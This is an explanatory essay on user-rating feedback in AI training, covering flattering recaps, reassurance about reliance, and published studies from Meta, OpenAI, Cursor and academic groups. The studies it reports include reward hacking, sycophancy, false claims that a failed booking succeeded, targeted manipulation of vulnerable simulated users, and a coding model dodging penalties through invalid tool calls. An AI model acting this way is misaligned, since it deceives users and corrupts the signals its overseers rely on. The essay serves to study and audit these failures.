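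The "50 minutes" is accurate, and a cheerful "glad we got this done" at the end of the first version would be too. It would make the last moment more pleasant without changing the account of the session. This could still inflate the secretary's evaluation through the peak-end rule, although it would be harsh to call it dishonest. A summary could also praise the secretary for turning to the assistant, which would be more an appeal for endorsement than an account of the work.

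### What an accurate recap is good for

The rowing club's secretary needs the accurate summary. Without it, the six uncertain pairs could stay on the list and some members could get two reminders, while the 11 people without an email address could get none. If the club elects a new secretary in spring, that person can also learn from the summary how the list was made, which the spreadsheet doesn't show.

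Recaps are most useful when work is unfinished, when someone else will take it over, or when an agent has done things the user didn't see. They are less useful after a three-minute exchange about a recipe, when the whole conversation is still on the screen. An assistant that lists accomplishments there is probably doing so out of habit, and an auditor may want to check whether its ratings are higher when it does.

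An accurate recap also gives the secretary a fairer basis for a rating. That rating may well be lower than the flattering recap would have received, because the accurate one mentions the assistant's mistake and gives the secretary chores at the very end. A developer that trained only on session ratings could therefore discourage the more useful summary.

The assistant can partly avoid this problem by reporting its mistake and the open questions first, then finishing with what now works. In the example, the assistant could end by telling the secretary that the list has 219 names and the reminder is written. This improves the session's last moment without leaving anything out, as long as the secretary reads to the end and the warnings are as easy to see as the good news.

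## Reassurance that reliance is healthy

The rowing club's assistant could have ended by telling the secretary that handing over the lists was a sensible way to use it. That remark would answer a question that might appear on a later survey, whether the secretary is comfortable relying on the assistant, rather than describe the work.

Reassurance is the most direct of the levers when the survey question is about reliance, because the user only has to repeat what the assistant said. Dissonance, effort and warm endings change how people feel about a session, which may or may not raise their ratings. If the question is about how the session went, reassurance has the same kind of effect as any other pleasant remark.

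### Four replies to a worried user

Suppose a newly qualified teacher has an AI assistant draft all his messages to parents. One evening he tells it, "I'm not sure I could write one of these on my own any more." At the end of term, a survey asks whether he is happy with how much he relies on the assistant.

The assistant could give a user reasons to be happy about relying on it. For example, it could tell a teacher that he still makes the judgments about each child and only hands over the wording. By Festinger and Carlsmith's reasoning, an extra reason for what he does should reduce his dissonance. The reason could also simply persuade him that his reliance is fine, and it may be true. Some users find such reasons without help. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a user with ADHD who admitted depending on ChatGPT to organise scattered thoughts, but defended this as a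 necessary relief.

It could also tell him that plenty of teachers do the same. An assistant seldom has figures to support such a claim, and even a correct figure can mislead. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so that is at least 1.2 million people. An assistant could truthfully tell a very attached user that over a million others feel the same way, and leave out that more than 99% of users show no sign of it.

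A third reply lowers the teacher's standard of comparison. If the assistant mentions people who can't answer a text message without it, he will seem independent next to them. But he was comparing himself with how he was a year ago, when he could write to parents unaided.

Finally, the assistant could tell him to stop being so hard on himself. His discomfort might have led him to write the next message alone, and without that discomfort he has less reason to practise. He would then approve more of his reliance even though nothing about it had improved. However, guilt doesn't always push people to use an assistant less. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who felt guilty about spending too little time with a companion chatbot.

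An assistant can give most of this reassurance in one sentence, such as "You're doing the hard part, lots of teachers work this way now, and you've nothing to feel guilty about." None of the studies here tested such a sentence. The closest evidence comes from ratings of conversations in which users handed over their judgment and from experiments with chatbots that take the user's side.

### What users approve of when they hand over their judgment

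*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a single transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs, or if the user hands moral judgments or important personal decisions to the assistant.

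To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and rated their potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these each day. Moderate and severe cases together made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

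The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of potential and across different subjects. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who come to an assistant for validation may also be more generous with their ratings.

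In about 50 cases from the main sample, users sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the ratings sample, conversations with signs of this kind of harm got a thumbs-up much less often than average.

By contrast, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs had a higher approval rate than average. Users can mark an assistant down only for harm they have noticed, and in the main sample most of these users still held the false belief and expressed no regret.

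Sharma and colleagues rated how dependent users were, but not whether the assistant told them that this was healthy. Their results are still suggestive, because the assistant most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. Telling dependent users that their reliance is healthy would often be an example of this.

They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select among the answers. The selected answers included about as many disempowering replies as a random selection would have. Training on this reward model would therefore be unlikely to make such replies much more common, but it wouldn't remove them either.

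### Experiments with a chatbot that takes the user's side

Experiments, unlike ratings from real conversations, can show whether agreeing with users causes them to rate an assistant more highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) begins by reporting that 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

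That figure appears to be in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected only posts with that verdict, which set the human rate at zero and made some gap inevitable, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to selection alone.

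They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after the endorsing reply than after the critical one, on scales up to 7.

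| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
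| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |

People rated the endorsing replies higher and were more willing to come back. They also became less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, and the fourth reply to the teacher would be expected to have the same effect. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

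The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap in ratings may come from people marking down the critical chatbot for being harsh. An earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers also found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Reassuring the teacher might earn a better rating than warning him, but no better than drafting the next message.

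Participants were also judging advice about a quarrel with someone else, whereas an assistant that calls the teacher's reliance healthy is vouching for itself. He may discount the reassurance if he remembers that the assistant's developer earns money from his subscription. In the second experiment, the endorsing reply influenced people more when they thought the adviser was objective. But many participants described the endorsing chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so users may not be very suspicious.

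In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed when a chatbot pretended to be an authority or pried into private matters, but they often missed flattery, which resembled ordinary politeness. A minority preferred some manipulative replies because they found them comforting or convenient.

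### Tests of how chatbots respond to dependence

Several tests examine what chatbots say to people who depend on them. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) took 53 Reddit posts about emotional ties to chatbots and used language models to generate 368 similar messages, such as one telling the chatbot that nobody else truly understands the writer. They sent each message once to four models, and another model graded the replies. All four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries.

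One of these replies comes very close to telling the user that reliance is healthy. When a user said they preferred AI company to people, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that "it's okay to appreciate the solace you find here" and only briefly mentioned other support. Kaffee and colleagues criticise replies like this for sounding much the same whether the user is casually friendly or intensely attached. But a user's message of one or two sentences rarely gives enough information to tell whether "it's okay" is wrong. A model could also score well by recommending friends or a therapist in every reply, including to people who already have both.

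*Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses simulated users whose dependence varies in severity. At one level, the user talks about withdrawing from people as "a choice you feel good about". At the next, the dependence has become a crisis with a risk of self-harm. This grading is useful because a good assistant should become less reassuring as the signs get worse. But a user who already feels good about withdrawing has no worry to soothe, so this scenario can't test whether an assistant would talk an uneasy user into approving of it.

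OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an evaluation of emotional reliance in which a grading model checks whether replies break company policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The share of replies that passed rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 97.6% for the October version. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the changes, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

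Later scores don't continue that series. OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, a report on voice models, gives pass rates of 91% and 89% on emotional reliance, up from 72% for the two models they replaced. Those figures come from artificial prompts that OpenAI selected to cause failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* likewise warns that its benchmarks use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. A pass also means only that a reply broke no rule, and telling the teacher that lots of people work this way probably breaks none.

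OpenAI has published a sample of the reply it wants when someone prefers ChatGPT to people. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, the chatbot thanks the user and says, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It then describes what other people can offer and asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. This reply is warm without telling the user that their reliance is healthy, and the user's answer could provide the facts needed to judge whether it is.

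These tests show that chatbots sometimes offer reassurance too easily, but none of them measures real users' approval of their own reliance before and after a chatbot's reply. Cheng and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that users reward such reassurance, though its effect on later endorsement remains unmeasured.

### Much reliance does no harm

A user's worry about relying on an AI assistant may be unfounded. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill but can still understand their situation and act on their values as well as before. Sharma and colleagues also say that deference is often appropriate, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice.

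Emotional reliance can be harmless too. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations that 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika donated. They looked for 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as a real companion or letting it interpret one's feelings. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but signs of harm, which included passing frustration with the chatbot, appeared in only 12 (10.5%).

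These figures can't show that companion apps are safe. Fewer than half of the people in the original survey donated usable conversations, and those who did may differ from the rest. Half of the histories with usable timestamps covered no more than a few hours, which is too short to show slow harm such as drifting away from friends. But the gap between 63.2% and 10.5% does mean an assistant shouldn't treat every sign of attachment as evidence of harm.

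Heavy use is also an unreliable sign of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that self-reported dependence did not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time spent. Participants who considered themselves dependent were more positive about chatbots than the others, so warm feelings towards an assistant in a survey don't rule out dependence.

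*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed posts and comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies, and some found them helpful. Other users compared their need for the chatbot's approval to an addiction, or described people who felt justified in cutting off friends because ChatGPT kept taking their side. The forum attracts people with strong feelings about ChatGPT, so it can't show which experience is more common.

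If the teacher's reliance is harmless, telling him so is accurate and kind. It may also correct his survey answer. A user embarrassed about a sensible habit will endorse it less than they would if they saw it clearly, just as the shop owner underrated a session after forgetting the duplicated invoice. Withholding reassurance from such a user would make the score less accurate, and lecturing them about dependence would be worse.

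### Earned and unearned reassurance

Whether reassurance is earned depends first on evidence about the particular user. Sharma and colleagues' dependence scale suggests what to look for, because its levels largely reflect how well people manage without the assistant. People with mild reliance check it out of habit but cope without it. At the moderate level, they have difficulty functioning when it is unavailable, and at the severe level they can't get through the day without it. The assistant could ask the teacher what happened the last time he had to write to a parent by himself, and whether he minds losing the skill. Unlike the habits of other teachers, his answers help show what he would "endorse on reflection", in the constitution's phrase.

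Earned reassurance also includes the costs. The teacher may get slower at writing, and one day he may need to answer a parent face to face. A user who relies on an assistant for emotional support also risks losing that support through changes they can't control. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* describes someone who used ChatGPT to recover from childhood trauma and lost that support when an update changed its replies. A user who still approves of the arrangement after hearing about such costs is better informed than one who has heard only the benefits.

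Suppose the teacher has said that he still writes the difficult messages himself and that the drafts save him an hour a night. The assistant might reply:

> That sounds like a reasonable trade, since you're still writing the hard ones. You'll probably get rusty at the routine ones, though. If that bothers you, you could write the next one yourself and I'll comment on it.

The last requirement is that the assistant would have said the opposite if the facts had been different. Imagine 100 worried users, of whom 80 rely on an assistant harmlessly and 20 do not. If it reassures 76 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, then 81% of the people it reassures are fine. That is barely above the 80% among all 100 users, so users learn almost nothing from being reassured. If it reassures the same 76 but only 6 of the 20, the figure is 93%, and a reassured user has some reason to feel relieved. An auditor therefore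 can't judge reassurance from one transcript, however sensible it sounds.

An auditor can instead keep the teacher's worried message the same and change the facts around it. In one version, the teacher writes the hard messages himself. In another, he left a parent waiting for four days because the assistant was unavailable. If the assistant gives him the same comfort both times, the comfort is unearned in both, even though it is correct in the first. The auditor should also check whether the assistant warns both versions of the teacher, because that response would be no better informed.

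Unrequested reassurance deserves more suspicion. The teacher raised the subject himself, so the assistant had to respond. If he had only asked for a message about a school trip, a closing line about how healthily he uses AI would not improve the message, but it could affect his answer if the survey about his reliance came next.

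## What models trained on user feedback have learned to do

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as risky, so training on these ratings could plausibly teach an assistant to please people without helping them. Several companies and research groups have trained models on user feedback, or on something close to it, and published the results.

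### What predicts a good rating and what causes one

Suppose a man asks an assistant how long to roast a chicken, gets his answer and types "thanks, that's all". The assistant wishes him a lovely evening, and he taps a heart. He was pleased because he had got what he wanted, which is also why he ended the conversation. Across many such conversations, messages containing a goodbye will have more hearts than other messages, even if the goodbyes themselves don't please users.

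A reward model trained on those records learns the association between goodbyes and hearts. It estimates P(heart | goodbye), the probability of a heart when a message happens to contain a goodbye. The effect of adding goodbyes depends instead on P(heart | do(goodbye)), the probability of a heart when someone inserts a goodbye regardless of how the conversation is going. If the first probability is 0.2% and the second is 0.1%, the same as for any other message, training will produce goodbyes that score well with the reward model but don't benefit users.

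Only something that causes higher ratings can be a lever. A habit that only correlates with good ratings raises the reward model's predictions but not users' actual ratings, though it can still make the assistant worse. A developer can tell the two apart by randomly assigning users to the old or new version. If predicted ratings rose in training but actual ratings stay flat, training has found a correlate. If both rise, something in the new version raises ratings, but the test doesn't show which part does so or whether the help improved.

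### Meta trains on hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can hold a finger on a reply to add a heart, but they do this for only about 0.1% of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on these hearts. The team preferred them to thumbs-ups partly because they better predicted which users would come back. When a user's share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These correlations don't show that getting more hearts causes users to stay.

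The reward model learned from a million replies, 100,000 of which had a heart. Hearts were far more common in this sample than in real use, because the model needed enough examples to learn from. Its input was the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. The team then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 for a safety one, and differed only in the weight of predicted hearts. Meta compared the versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

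| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

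Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version (published margin of error about 1% to 19%) and 28% in the aggressive one (about 19% to 37%). These margins are too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send dozens. The smaller rise could therefore be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't.

Even the larger rise was only 280 extra hearts per million replies. With every version, more than 99.8% of replies got no heart, so the test provides little evidence of what most users thought.

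The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Under the usual formula for such models, a gap of 0.25 means an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 56% of the time. If Meta didn't rescale the scores, the aggressive version became noticeably but not drastically less helpful.

Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

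The live test is good evidence that the models learned to do something that causes users to give more hearts. The predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions, and hearts from real users rose by 9.7% and 28%. The comparison is rough because the predictions come from a fixed set of prompts, but much of the predicted gain evidently carried over.

### How much of the rise came from goodbyes

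The oddest new behavior was saying goodbye. One of the heart-trained versions answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". The aggressive version replied to a user who was typing gibberish by wishing them well and saying "Bye!" turn after turn. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the goodbyes may not have produced the extra hearts.

It can't have produced many of them. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Let h be the average heart rate, and suppose that the goodbye caused the whole of that difference, which is generous. Adding a goodbye then raises a message's chance of a heart from h to 2h. The aggressive version said "bye" in an extra 2.08% of messages, so its heart rate should rise by

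0.0208 × (2h − h) ≈ 0.02h,

or about 2%. That leaves about 26 of the 28 percentage points unexplained. For the moderate version, the same sum gives 1.3% out of 9.7%. To account for the full 28%, a message with "bye" in it would have to be more than 14 times as likely as an average one to get a heart.

Most of the gain must have come from something else, and Han and colleagues think the warmer tone contributed. But counting "bye" misses other ways of closing a conversation, such as "take care" or "have a wonderful day". Both heart-trained versions also ended only about half as many replies with a question like "How can I help you further?" If these other closings attract hearts too, closing as a whole explains more than 2% of the gain.

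Closings could also raise the rate of hearts by shortening conversations, because Meta counts hearts per message. Suppose users give one heart across 100 ten-message conversations, a rate of 0.1%. If early farewells cut each conversation to eight messages, the same one heart gives a rate of 0.125%, a 25% increase. Counting hearts per conversation or per user would remove this effect.

The model seems to have learned to say goodbye, even to someone typing gibberish, because people often tap a heart as they leave a conversation contented. The goodbye itself doesn't make them contented. The cheerful tone is more likely to be a cause of the hearts, although no version of the model changed only the tone. The results also don't test the peak-end rule, since a heart rates one reply rather than the whole session.

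Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This should stop an assistant from saying goodbye to a user who has just arrived. It would do less to prevent a gushing farewell after an adequate answer.

### Why thumbs-ups gather at the end

A second Meta team had the same problem with thumbs-ups. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was engagement, measured by how many people used the characters and how much they used them. These measures don't show how much the characters helped anyone. The team trained models to predict several reactions, including thumbs-ups, hearts and whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes.

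Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so a reward model trained on those clicks learns to score pleasantries highly. Nie and colleagues found other misleading patterns. Users seldom rewarded an early clarifying question but did reward the concrete answer that followed, so the reward model scored long answers above clarifying questions. It also gave too much weight to how pleased the user had sounded before the reply. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, so the model could predict reactions from the kind of conversation, regardless of the reply's quality.

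Praise typed into the chat has similar problems. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two large collections of chatbot conversations. In the collection from a site where people compare models, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it to encourage it. In the other collection, which is closer to everyday use, praise tended to follow good, specific requests. The comparison is approximate because a language model identified the praise and often disagreed with human labels. Still, training on praise from the first collection would partly reward a model for giving in to pressure to break its rules.

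Meta's twelfth version became better at scoring well with a reward model without becoming more engaging to people. On conversations from real users, a reward model scored the new version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, the number of people engaging hardly changed (+0.05%), and the amount they engaged fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised these measures by 4.47% and 18.2%.

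Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They cite the failed version, along with the biases in users' reactions, as a reason not to use predicted reactions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. The failure doesn't clearly count against thumbs-ups, because the main reward in this project came from annotators who compared replies. Predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chatting now only help to rank candidate replies, and the best candidates become training examples. A pleasant sign-off can therefore still help a reply rank slightly higher.

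Some habits grow even if no reward favours them. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that it couldn't prefer replies that had them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in a conversation, which training can amplify. So if an auditor finds that an assistant has started saying goodbye more often, they can't assume that users' ratings taught it to.

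### The ChatGPT update that looked good in testing

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

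Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

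The live test caught Meta's failed version because users engaged with it less, but it missed the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update because users liked it. This suggests that something in the update did appeal to users, at least for a few days. OpenAI's case is the more worrying one because a live test that measures users' approval can expose a habit that raises only the reward model's scores, but not one that also raises users' approval.

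The update combined several changes, so OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The account also gives no figures for the live test. Its explanation is still plausible, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated a chatbot more highly when it took their side.

Afterwards OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the live tests look good. It still considered thumbs-down clicks useful, because they usually mean something went wrong.

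### A booking that never happened

Training an assistant to manipulate real, vulnerable people to see how far it goes would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The assistant was a small Llama model that had already been through safety training. The simulated users talked to it and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it directly on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

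In one setting, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, and the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted the error. With training, the assistant increasingly told them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it asked for more details without mentioning the error, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

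The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim it had made bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by mentioning the weather. That is harder for an auditor to spot, since an honest assistant might also mention the weather. The auditor needs to know why the assistant mentioned it, and the transcript may reveal this only if it includes the failed tool call.

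Another setting imitated therapy. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use, and their background descriptions made them sound gullible or dependent on the assistant. The assistant learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. The model trained in this setting scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

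An average over all users could therefore hide a lever that works on only a few of them. To check whether an assistant reassures users about relying on it, an auditor would need to look separately at users who sound dependent, because the assistant might comfort them and be candid with everyone else.

The simulated users' ratings were the training signal in these experiments, so the models learned what caused good ratings. But Williams and colleagues also decided what those users would reward. Their study shows that a simple training method will exploit such weaknesses in users if they exist, but not how many real people have them. The false booking requires the fewest assumptions about users, because a sensible person who can't see the error has every reason to be pleased with a confirmation until they discover the problem at the airport.

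### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers from before and after its training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right, with access to the story. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

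The researchers did not train on the evaluators' ratings. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in answers people approved | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | Wrong answers people accepted, after training |
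|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the original's.

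This looks like better evidence about causes than the evidence from simulated users, because the trained model's habits worked on real people. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and the reward model was never given the story. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so little was left to reward except sounding persuasive.

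Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences. They restored the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had produced no improvement. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result.

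The critics' rerun covers one of the three versions and had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether people would still have accepted more wrong answers. The criticism weakens the programming result less, although the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real evaluators don't have time to check long texts. The critics, one of whom also worked on the simulated-user study, don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

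Wen and colleagues' result on the reading task is probably about models that can't earn rewards honestly. The assistant with the broken booking tool was in the same position, since no truthful answer would have pleased its users. Real assistants also get requests that they can't fulfil or whose results nobody can check, such as predicting whether a first novel will sell. Training on ratings is more likely to teach persuasion on such requests than on a spreadsheet whose totals the user can verify.

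### A coding model trained on live users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Much of the feedback comes from what users do rather than from their stated opinions. In a live test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

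Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards. The training system originally threw out any example in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits dropped until the team noticed and changed the reward.

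These habits exploited the way the company turned users' behaviour into rewards. They neither correlated with users' approval nor caused it, so they aren't levers, although they made the product worse. Composer's questions contrast with Meta AI, which asked about half as many follow-up questions after training on hearts. Users only sometimes need a question, but training pushed each model in the direction its reward favoured. To predict what an assistant will learn from user feedback, an auditor therefore has to know which signal the developer uses and how it treats cases where that signal is missing.

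Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder, because people trying to get work done notice when a model stops being useful. This argument is more convincing for Cursor than for Meta's hearts. A friendly tone does little to persuade users to keep broken code, although they may also keep it because nobody has found the bug yet.

Jackson and colleagues expect user feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users will come back after several hours and judge the finished result, instead of reacting to each edit within the hour. The researchers expect these judgments to be rarer but clearer, and to depend more on the agent's final report.

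## Which levers training could find

Cursor's coding model asked more questions once questions scored better than risky edits. Training on ratings can strengthen a lever in the same way, but only if the lever sometimes appears in the model's replies and brings some benefit before the user gives the rating.

### What trial and error requires

Training can find a lever by trial and error only if the assistant already uses it sometimes and using it raises the score within the rated unit. The lever must also work on enough raters, and other parts of the reward must not subtract more than the lever adds.

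Suppose an assistant ends a share p of its sessions with a flattering summary, which adds d to the expected reward for each. If its other sessions earn R, the overall average is R + pd. Training changes p indirectly, by adjusting the model's internal numbers. In the simplest case, a single number θ sets p through an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, so it raises the average reward by p(1 − p)d times as much. Standard methods adjust θ in proportion to this gain, which makes the push towards the behaviour proportional to

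p(1 − p)d.

In an invented example, the reward runs from 0 to 1. If flattering summaries appear in 30% of sessions and add 0.05 to the reward, the push toward them is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0105. If a needless detour that makes users work harder appears in 2% of sessions and adds 0.01, the push toward it is about 0.0002, or about one-fiftieth as large.

Ratings also vary for many reasons unrelated to the lever, which widens the gap. If their standard deviation is σ and they are the only reward, an effect can be distinguished from chance after roughly 4σ² / (p(1 − p)d²) rated sessions. With σ = 0.25, that is about 480 sessions for the summary and 128,000 for the detour. A small company might never collect enough ratings for its model to learn the detour, but Meta, which trained its model of hearts on a million replies, might collect enough.

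Most developers combine several rewards, so d is really a balance:

d = wu − c.

Here u is the average rise in users' ratings, w is the weight the developer gives those ratings, and c is what the behaviour loses on everything else. If ratings have a weight of 0.3, a summary that raises them by 0.05 adds only 0.015 to the total score. Training would then discourage the summary if an accuracy check took off 0.02.

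### Small beginnings and small minorities

Training may lead an assistant to depend on a lever it hardly used at first. In most of the settings that Williams and colleagues simulated, the assistant almost always behaved well before training, and their method searched for higher-scoring replies only by random sampling. Harmful habits still appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the Llama model in the main experiments. Williams and colleagues think the method may be good at picking up subtle differences between replies that are all initially harmless.

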